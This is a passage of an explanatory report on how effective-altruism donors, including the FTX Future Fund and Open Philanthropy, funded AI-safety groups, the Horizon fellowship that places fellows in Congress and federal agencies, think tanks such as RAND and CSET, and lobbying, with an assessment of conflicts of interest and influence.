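Other recipients settled on very different terms. The American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay $22.5 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to *Habryka's Quick takes*. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX funds. GiveWell had forwarded a $1.5 million grant to global health charities before the collapse. The estate asked GiveWell and the intermediary that supplied the grant to each repay half, less costs, and GiveWell paid $625,000. The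 share a charity repaid seems to have depended on its reserves and negotiations as well as the law.

Habryka argued that bankruptcy law treats nonprofits too harshly. Congress has shielded some charitable gifts from clawback, but only those from individuals, and he wanted the protection to cover gifts from companies and foundations. Another participant in the discussion replied that this would not have helped here, because the protection does not apply when a donor intended to defraud creditors. He added that the charities had got some good out of the money, while the victims had got nothing. If gifts were safe soon after payment, the owner of a failing business would have a reason to give away whatever was left. The reply is persuasive for a donor like FTX, which gave very large sums in its last months.

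### Did the warnings soften?

In these three cases, grantees' warnings about AI did not visibly soften after the FTX money was gone, though they should have if the grantees were giving them because FTX paid them to.

In May 2023, about six months after FTX failed, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction, which became the best-known catastrophic risk claim of the year. By then FTX could no longer reward the centre, which faced a possible demand for millions of dollars. If the centre had adopted these views to please Bankman-Fried, it would have had good reason to move to a less contentious subject.

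Lightcone is a better case because its views are on record from before FTX existed. It began running LessWrong in 2017, and by 2018 the forum was publishing research on how advanced AI might go wrong. Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX in 2019. In *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, a 2023 appeal for $3 million to $6 million, Habryka described money as "quite tight since the collapse of FTX" but still presented the work as a way to reduce existential risk. He was blunter in his 2024 appeal, where he expected harm from a decision to build "machine gods beyond our comprehension and control".

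By 2024 Lightcone had lost Open Philanthropy's support as well. In an appeal to potential donors, Habryka said that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it, apparently because Open Philanthropy was avoiding grants that might damage Moskovitz's reputation. Lightcone's annual budget had fallen from $8 million to $3 million. In the same appeal, Habryka wrote that the social circle around AI safety had probably done roughly as much harm as good, which is some evidence that he was not shaping his opinions to suit his funders.

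The Alignment Research Center's case is much weaker evidence on this question, because the centre hardly went without funding. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* grant list records a new grant of exactly $1.25 million in November 2022. Open Philanthropy described the money as general support over two years and did not mention FTX, but the matching sum and date still suggest that it replaced FTX money. The centre lost one donor who cared about AI risk and gained money from another, so it had no financial reason to change its message.

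Other grantees also found replacements for FTX's money, which weakens the whole test. Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for AI Safety. Tallinn continued to support Lightcone, and Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave Lightcone $1 million each in 2023. Because such donors remained after the collapse, grantees who wanted to replace FTX's money still had a financial incentive to warn about AI, whether or not they were sincere.

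Timing also complicates the comparison, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and public interest in AI risk rose sharply. LessWrong's traffic peaked in 2023, and Habryka attributed much of the increase to ChatGPT and to new writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Even a group whose concern had depended partly on money might have become more vocal in those months. The comparison also includes only three organisations that survived, so it leaves out anyone who lost a small grant, took a job in another field and stopped talking about AI.

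Recipients of small Future Fund grants would make a better sample. By June 2022 regrantors alone had made 110 grants of under $50,000, many of them to students or people changing careers. A researcher could find out which recipients got replacement funding, and whether the others changed their views on AI or only changed jobs.

The loss of FTX's money clearly affected how much its grantees could do, as Lightcone's smaller budget shows, but it did not visibly change what they said. This is strong evidence against the idea that FTX bought their opinions, but weaker evidence against the idea that a group of like-minded donors decides which opinions can support a career.

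Bankman-Fried's crime has no bearing on whether the warnings about AI are correct, because how dangerous an AI system is does not depend on his honesty. The fraud is a reason to think less of the people who vouched for him, and perhaps to rely less on their word alone, but it does not weaken the technical arguments or experiments.

### Vetting and dependence

It is hard to say how far grantees should have seen the fraud coming. DeepLearning.AI concluded that organisations seeking money must vet their donors carefully. That is sensible advice, but it would probably not have uncovered this fraud. FTX's own professional investors missed it, and a small charity has neither the accountants nor the right to inspect a donor's books. The people running the Future Fund were better placed to ask questions, but their published account describes checks on grant recipients and none on the source of the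 money.

Grantees could more easily have seen that the money was fragile. It came mainly from one person, whose fortune came from a young cryptocurrency business, and the fund had not disclosed any endowment that would outlast him. Even without suspecting a crime, grantees could have seen that a fall in cryptocurrency prices might end the grants.

FTX also encouraged some grantees to grow. Habryka said it had urged Lightcone to expand aggressively when money for AI safety was plentiful. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million more on renovations, and by 2024 owed $1 million a year in interest. The Alignment Research Center could act on principle quickly because most of its grant was still unspent.

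Losing one donor can also leave a group more dependent on another. Tallinn's help with the Lightcone settlement was partly an advance on his future gifts. He arranged to pay only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Lightcone until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million. The fund was the only one of Lightcone's three big funders left after it lost FTX and Open Philanthropy.

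## How funded fellows are placed in Congress and federal agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service also depended on one donor at first. Horizon, a nonprofit in Washington, recruits people who understand AI or biotechnology, teaches them how government works, and pays them as policy fellows while they work for a fixed term in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank. A fellow in a senator's office works alongside the staff every day, whereas a lobbyist has to ask them for a meeting. That closeness made Horizon controversial in October 2023, when Politico reported on its funders in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

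### From grant to desk

Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, got the idea while hiring for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. As he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and hiring them was risky. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI, and he found few programmes that could train technical people in policy.

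In 2022 Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for a first class of fellows. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive the money, so Open Philanthropy incubated the project while he ran it. After one cycle he launched Horizon as an independent charity with further grants from Open Philanthropy. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year.

Fellows now start their placements about a year after applying. *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a Horizon advertisement reposted by Binghamton University, describes the process for 2027 fellows. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. It assesses candidates through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. It looks for expertise in a technology, which can come from a job, coursework or serious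 private study, and does not require policy experience.

From January to March, the new fellows train part-time and online so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. In April and May, fellows choose which offices to approach, and the offices make their own offers. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares fellows for interviews. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place. Horizon decides who gets the training, introductions and salary, but it does not assign fellows to particular offices.

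Fellows start work in the summer, usually for a year with the chance of a second. Horizon pays most of them $130,000, up from $105,000 in 2023, plus $17,000 towards benefits. Junior fellows have a base salary of $78,000 and six-month terms, and can work only in think tanks. A new senior level, for people with roughly 12 or more years' experience, pays at least $190,000. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he did not want low pay to put people off, but he also did not want to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

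The host directs the fellow's daily work, which is not always about AI. One early fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Others studied technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia, or how to audit AI tools for equity. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows in Congress would help draft legislation and educate members about technology.

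### Agencies and Congress follow different rules

Politico reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows both in federal agencies and on Capitol Hill. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) repeated this claim, which is right about agencies but probably wrong about Congress.

The act allows nonprofits to assign employees to a "Federal agency". The definition of that term, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It does not list congressional committees or the offices of senators and representatives. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, can add "similar agencies" of the legislative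 branch, but a senator's office has little in common with a listed body such as the Botanic Garden.

To place a fellow in a federal agency, a nonprofit must first be certified by an agency. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* requires nonprofits to submit their articles of incorporation, bylaws, proof of tax status and a description of their relevant activities, but not a list of donors. Certification is permanent, and other agencies can accept it. The agency and the nonprofit then sign an agreement on the fellow's goals, supervision and pay. The agency can cover all, some or none of the cost. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for two more.

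Either side can end an assignment at any time, so a nonprofit can formally withdraw a fellow whose work it dislikes. None of the reporting on Horizon describes it doing so.

Federal conflict-of-interest law bars fellows in agencies from taking part in a matter in which they, their immediate family or their organisation has a financial interest. For example, a fellow who owned shares in an AI company could not work on a decision affecting that company's value. The law would probably not stop a fellow from working on a policy that Horizon's donors merely favour, because wanting a rule to pass is not a financial interest.

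Horizon's programme appears to conflict with some of OPM's guidance. An assignee should already have worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position, but Horizon starts paying fellows when their placements begin. OPM also tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent jobs or use assignments to help people change careers, and Horizon's main purpose is to help people move into public service. Horizon may have a way to meet these conditions, or agencies may take some fellows under other hiring powers, but neither Horizon's advertisement nor the press coverage explains which.

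Congress makes its own ethics rules. The House Ethics Committee allows outside organisations to sponsor fellows as long as this gives no undue advantage to special interests. An office should not assign a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, except by adding to the fellow's knowledge. The same restriction covers anyone else the fellow is affiliated with, including an employer.

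In separate guidance, the House Ethics Committee says the sponsor should be independent of the congressional office and willing to state its role in writing. Members can choose their fellows but cannot raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices. A fellow whom the House does not pay is not a House employee, so the limits on gifts do not automatically apply. The committee nevertheless "strongly advises" offices to hold such fellows to the staff rules in *The House Gift Rule*, an archived page from 2012.

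These rules mainly concern the sponsor, here Horizon. They require an office to know that Horizon pays its fellow, but don't explicitly cover Horizon's own donors. They also don't specify whether a donor "benefits" when Congress passes a law the donor believes will prevent a catastrophe. The House guidance does not bind senators, and four of the offices that Politico's report focused on belonged to senators.

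### What Politico found

Politico reported that Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was working on AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a Horizon fellow. Photographs showed the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices at a closed meeting of senators, researchers and technology executives in September 2023.

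Politico asked the congressional offices what their fellows did.

| Office | Fellow's field | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich, Democrat | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior staff always supervise the fellow |
| Sen. Mike Rounds, Republican | AI | No reply |
| Sen. Todd Young, Republican | Biosecurity | Limited work on AI, and more on a national biotechnology commission |
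| Sen. Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | AI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing; the senator makes his own decisions |
| House Science Committee | AI | Policy staff direct the fellow's work on the committee's priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | Worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, then joined the permanent staff |

Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Some were at think tanks that also received Open Philanthropy grants, including CSET and the RAND Corporation.

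The offices had a reason to play down the role of outsiders, but their answers are specific enough to be useful. Young's fellow and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee spent much of their time on subjects other than rules for advanced AI. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, whose chief executive had urged Congress to adopt licensing. Blumenthal's office refused to describe the fellow's role, so it is unclear whether the fellow had any part in the proposal.

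Politico also found a document about the fellowship that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme was willing to take people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the passage about shared interests.

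Zwetsloot and Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, both denied that the programme screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Zwetsloot's team were its consultants. The document does not prove them wrong, since inviting people who share an interest is different from rejecting those who don't. But it shows that the funder wanted such people to apply at the start, and inviting them can skew the applicant pool even without screening.

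A person close to Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagreed about both effective altruism and export controls (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). Some had published essays criticising predictions of an AI apocalypse or opposing heavy regulation. This is good evidence against a strict test of belief, but finding out how common the sceptics are would take a survey of the fellows.

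### Conflict of interest and disclosure

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, called the fellowship a conflict of interest and described it as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress." He argued that fellows in Congress should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest, or draft laws or advise legislators on subjects where their backers might gain.

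Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals and that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and hosts set their own agendas, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Levine denied that financial interest motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees.

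These replies are convincing on whether fellows take orders but weak on Stretton's broader point. A donor who cares about AI risk can benefit from having more people in Congress who understand the subject, even if no one instructs them. Horizon's policy on donations also depends on judging a donor's motives, and Open Philanthropy's interest in AI policy was publicly known. But Stretton goes too far in describing Horizon as the AI industry. Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic but was not an AI company. His rule would also be very strict in practice, because few organisations will pay for experts on a subject where they have no policy interest.

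The fellow who came from OpenAI fits his complaint better. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked about such moves, Zwetsloot said some former employees are quite critical of the big AI companies because of what they saw there. Zwetsloot had worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months. His answer is plausible, but Horizon could offer more reassurance by disclosing whether fellows still hold shares in their former employers.

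David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked people to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, using a seemingly separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

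In response, Levine and Zwetsloot stressed that Horizon operated separately from Open Philanthropy. This addressed who controlled Horizon, but Skaggs was asking what legislators and the public would know. Levine would not tell Politico how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the figure was still changing. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy.

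The charge of deliberate concealment is weaker. Horizon published its fellows' biographies and placements, which Politico used in its reporting, and Zwetsloot discussed the original grant openly with The Chronicle of Philanthropy the following month. Someone who looked could find the connection, but a legislator listening to a fellow's advice might know about Horizon without knowing who funded it. Naming Horizon's main donors in each placement agreement would largely fix this and take little effort from Horizon or the office.

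### Fellows with other backers

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other organisations place technology fellows in Congress. These include TechCongress, a nonprofit that recruits technologists, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). In December 2023, Politico reported that large AI companies were backing an AAAS programme for fellows working on AI.

The company money raises a more serious conflict of interest than Horizon's funding in one respect. A single clause in a bill can reduce an AI company's sales or open a market to it, and its managers have a duty to care about that. Horizon's policy is to take no government or corporate money, according to a profile by fundsforNGOs. A donor such as Moskovitz may also have investments, but the grants come from a charity that sells no products.

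The fact that companies also fund fellows does not make Horizon's arrangement acceptable, however. Both programmes put an intermediary between the donor and the congressional office, so a rule that applies only to the sponsor misses the donor in both cases. Stretton's standard would cover both programmes if offices applied it to the original source of the money.

The programmes are also less separate than the comparison implies. According to the data service Cause IQ, Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS, and about $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for fellowships. These grants are too small to give Horizon control over a large society like AAAS. But because some of the alternatives to Horizon have taken its money, counting fellowship programmes overstates how many independent sources fund them.

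Politico's later article *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quoted one assessment that the money behind AI fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" towards groups linked to effective altruism. That may have been true of the number of fellows, but AI companies also provided money.

### Horizon since 2023

Horizon has grown considerably since the controversy. It advertised more than 85 fellows and alumni in mid-2025, according to Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and more than 100 a year later. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives a cohort size of 27. It also says Horizon has placed more than 150 people, but its source for that number, Horizon's review of 2025, counts career moves through all of Horizon's programmes, not only fellowships.

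The newer programmes reach people at other career stages. A part-time Career Accelerator supports professionals moving into AI policy over three to twelve months and academics who want to do policy projects alongside their research (La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, 2026).

In July 2026 Horizon also sought experienced people for executive branch offices working on AI security, with placements to start as soon as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) listed salaries of $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. Those senior salaries exceed what most federal jobs pay, which is in tension with Zwetsloot's earlier concern about attracting people who would not stay on government pay. However, this programme has the different aim of filling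 urgent gaps with people who can contribute immediately, many of whom may have worked in government before.

Horizon's funding is clearer than it was in 2023, but not fully transparent. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this (39%) in 2023. That one gift was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first independent year. With a reserve of that size, an organisation can displease the donor who provided it and still operate for a while.

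Another $14 million, or 46%, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor recommend gifts while public filings show only the organisation managing the account. Moskovitz and Tuna's share could therefore be higher than 39%. Horizon may also have found several other large donors, as Zwetsloot said in 2023 it needed to do. Horizon could clarify this by naming everyone who gives above a certain amount.

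Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles, including jobs at the State Department and the Pentagon. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier, undated assessment that recommends Horizon to donors, put the figure at 100% but cautioned that it was too early to judge the effect on careers. Policy roles can include think tank jobs, so neither figure gives the share who stayed in government. The figures also don't show how many would have entered policy anyway, since applicants already want to do this work.

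Retention matters to the argument about influence because the outside salary ends after a year or two. A former fellow who joins the permanent staff of a Senate committee answers to the committee and no longer has a direct financial tie to Horizon. But a donor who paid for one year of that person's work may have helped choose an adviser who stays in government for ten years.

### Fellows and legislation

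Horizon's fellows had access to offices that were writing AI policy, and they brought technical knowledge that those offices had trouble hiring for. Many fellows shared a funder with the think tanks advising the same offices. No public evidence shows that any fellow changed a bill on a donor's behalf. The closest cases concern export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support.

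The Washington Examiner found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned work on export controls. One had supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers them. Both received offers to continue working in government. The profiles show that fellows worked on a policy their funder's allies cared about, but almost anyone in those two offices might have done the same.

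In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during the fellowship his office had worked with the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the GAIN AI Act.

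The timing and subject are equally consistent with influence and with a senator getting help for something he already wanted to do. National security hawks also favour restricting chip sales to China, for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, and an office planning such a bill would have good reason to choose a fellow who understood chips. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require drafts, emails or testimony showing what the office intended before the fellow arrived and what the fellow changed.

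Horizon has placed fellows with both parties, so party loyalty does not explain its placements. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon fellows have also gone to centrist and conservative think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation.

A fellow's influence probably depends most on who else in the office understands AI. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is staffing up*, reported that no member of the House appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI. In most offices, AI was one of several subjects a staffer covered, and members relied on committee staff for technical knowledge. Where nobody else has time to study a bill's technical details, a fellow can strongly influence which experts the office calls and which problems it notices, even if no donor asks for anything.

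Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting an AI specialist of his own, and Irwin reported that other members may do the same. Zwetsloot had told Politico three years earlier that government offices should ideally have permanent in-house experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. He hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

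## Grants to think tanks, lobbying groups and newsrooms

Congressional staff often turn to think tanks for help with AI, and by 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding several of those they relied on. The best-documented case is RAND, a large research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s. In the year RAND received its main AI grants from Open Philanthropy, its staff wrote a plan for licensing AI developers, testified in Congress and supplied text for a presidential order.

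### The gifts to RAND

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. In May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks. Biosecurity overlaps with AI safety because AI models might help someone develop a biological weapon. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both sums at his discretion. He had been the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and then worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described him as a luminary of effective altruism.

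Open Philanthropy let Matheny choose which projects to fund with the $5.5 million, whereas an ordinary research grant pays for a project that the researchers have described in advance. It said his earlier work had impressed it. According to Open Philanthropy, he put the money into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund meant to give policymakers information they needed. More gifts followed on the same terms.

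| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5m | Training in technology policy, and a research fund |
| May 2023 | $10m, later $14m | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5m | Emerging technology |
| After July 2024 | $6m | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5m | Policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |

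The higher biosecurity figure comes from Open Philanthropy, which probably added to the original gift. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records the October 2023 gift, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records the most recent one. Together the gifts total $38.5 million, not counting support in July 2024 that Open Philanthropy mentions without giving the amount.

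Published totals for this donor's 2023 gifts to RAND are too low. Politico's "more than $15 million" covers the April and May gifts, while Senator Ted Cruz's later figure of $16 million covers the two AI gifts and leaves out the biosecurity gift. All three add up to at least $26 million. RAND gets most of its income from government, so losing this donor would not have threatened its survival, though it might have ended much of the AI work Matheny was building up.

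### An unpublished licensing proposal

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked alongside Matheny in the White House, emailed his detailed proposal for a licensing regime to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. The licences would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott said he had already shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

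RAND confirmed the contents of the email. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that Alstott wanted to keep the proposal private because it was not yet final. That is plausible, since people who draft laws often circulate them privately. But Alstott thought the proposal was finished enough to show to 40 staffers, and keeping it private meant that opponents of licensing could not respond to it.

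Open Philanthropy's April gift probably did not pay for the proposal, because by the 19th of that month Alstott had already written a detailed version and taken it around Congress. More likely, the money let RAND expand work that Alstott and Matheny already believed in.

Hiday said the 2023 gifts did not affect RAND's recommendations, and that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes." Such guidelines can stop a donor from demanding a different conclusion, but they matter less when the donor and the researchers agreed from the start. It is unclear whether they covered Alstott's proposal, because he said it was not a RAND report, though the staffers who read it would have known where he worked.

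In September 2023, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, particularly biological ones. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Dewey Murdick, executive director of CSET, which shared a donor with Alstott's institution, testified at the same hearing. Matheny also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in The Washington Post.

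### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to develop safety standards.

The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny had told RAND staff at an internal meeting that month that the organisation's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". In December, Politico described a larger role, reporting that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in the fourth section. Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised this reporting in a letter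 to Matheny (2024).

RAND described its part more modestly, saying it made initial recommendations for some provisions. It has also said that Matheny had no role in crafting the order. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), Hiday described such work as RAND's ordinary business of researching important topics and sharing the results.

An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond a "technical assistance operation" and become an "influence operation", because it had proposed key provisions rather than simply helping officials carry out their own priorities. The opinion site Liberty Nation reproduced the remarks.

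RAND's account and Politico's could both be true, since an initial recommendation can be a substantial draft. It is unclear whether officials asked for help with rules they already wanted or got the idea from RAND. Even if they already wanted the rules, RAND would have had some influence, because officials with little time tend to edit the draft they are given.

Cruz pointed out that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate in September, which is some evidence of influence. But if RAND staff were already advising the White House by September, the testimony may have described ideas officials had already accepted. Cruz's letter is also partisan. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, although its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and he treated the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans.

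Some RAND employees worried that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter. Their concerns deserve more weight than Cruz's because the employees had less to gain from raising them.

### The planned federal award

RAND also stood to receive government money for related work. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST with concerns about research grants it planned to make through its new AI Safety Institute. They did not name the recipients, but two unnamed people with knowledge of the plan said RAND was one of them, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. In a footnote to the letter, they cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic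 peer review.

After the story appeared, RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick said the committee had misrepresented the think tank, according to *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). The complaint about peer review would apply to most think tanks, which usually review their own reports, but legislators can still reasonably ask about it when an agency is choosing whose research to buy.

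NIST had good reasons to seek outside help, because it was short of money and the order had given it a lot of new work. But if Politico's reporting is right, RAND helped draft the section that created some of that work, and NIST then planned to pay RAND for research in the same area. That would be a conflict of interest no matter who RAND's donors were. An open competition with published criteria would have largely resolved it.

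### Georgetown and the Center for a New American Security

CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more than RAND did. It received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Together, these grants made up almost all of its funding. Its spokesperson, Tessa Baker, told Politico that CSET keeps "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasise the harms AI is already causing.

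Baker's claim is credible for the early years, because CSET already had $55 million and could risk displeasing its donor. The claim is less certain for the months before the 2021 renewal.

CSET also supplied staff to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, after joining the White House, hired Benjamin Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which also allows nonprofits to lend fellows to federal agencies. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

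Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for his government work, unlike a Horizon fellow's. Buchanan said he followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The Examiner acknowledged that donors often back people who already agree with them, and that Buchanan's ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated his opinions. The grants may have had more effect through the network they supported. Matheny founded CSET, brought one of its senior staff into the White House, and then ran RAND, where Alstott, another former White House colleague, worked on licensing. An official who consulted CSET, the White House and RAND could have been hearing from much the same group of people.

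The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, received several smaller grants from Open Philanthropy, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, a researcher who later advocated licensing. The centre told Politico that it takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts money from many sources for purposes that fit its mission. That is a weak defence of a grant for one person's work, because legislators take advice from the researcher rather than the institution.

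Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the organization also funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. But the two think tank leaders and two researchers whose work drew the most attention in 2023 all warned about long-term risks, and at least three of them supported licensing.

### Registered lobbying

Groups worried about extinction mostly avoided direct lobbying until late 2023, when the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, two separate nonprofits, registered their first lobbyists. Each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of the year, according to *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (Bordelon, 2024). Between them, they received money from Open Philanthropy and from Lightspeed Grants, a programme that Jaan Tallinn backed.

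The Center for AI Policy wanted a law that would make developers liable for "severe harms" and require permits for high-risk systems. It also wanted regulators to be able to pause AI projects in a clear emergency. Critics told Bordelon that such rules would favour big companies and draw attention away from existing harms.

The Future of Life Institute had far more money than either group. The cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin gave it in 2021 was worth roughly $665 million, more than 1,600 times what either group was spending per year on lobbying in late 2023. Under the spending test available to American charities, even the richest can spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying, so most of the gift has to go to other work, including research, public campaigns and grants to other organisations.

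Companies lobbied on a much larger scale. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 566 organisations that lobbied on AI and related subjects in 2023, up from 272 the year before. They hired 2,136 lobbyists, or 3,410 if each person is counted once per client. Of the 3,410, 85% represented corporate interests. The US Chamber of Commerce had 81, Microsoft 60 and Amazon 35. Technology companies accounted for about a fifth of the total, because banks, carmakers, hospitals and many others also had an interest in AI rules.

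The sums are harder to compare. Public Citizen cites a finding by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, that organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on lobbying that year, but this total covers every issue they lobbied on. It averages about $239 million a quarter, nearly 1,200 times what the two safety groups spent together, which is far too high a ratio for AI lobbying alone. Even if only 1% of the total concerned AI, these organisations would have outspent the two groups by about 12 to 1.

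Including think tanks changes the comparison considerably. Open Philanthropy gave RAND alone at least $26 million in 2023, while companies spent $9.6 million on a year of lobbying under the 1% assumption. Not all of the $26 million was for AI work, and these figures leave out the policy research that companies pay for. Still, AI safety donors probably came much closer to matching companies' spending on expert advice than on lobbyists.

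Most of the company lobbyists also argued for the opposite policy. They mainly wanted to persuade Congress that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States should not copy the European Union's AI law, according to *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press article on ABC News. Lawmakers and lobbyists judged the campaign successful because Congress had not acted on any bill to regulate AI.

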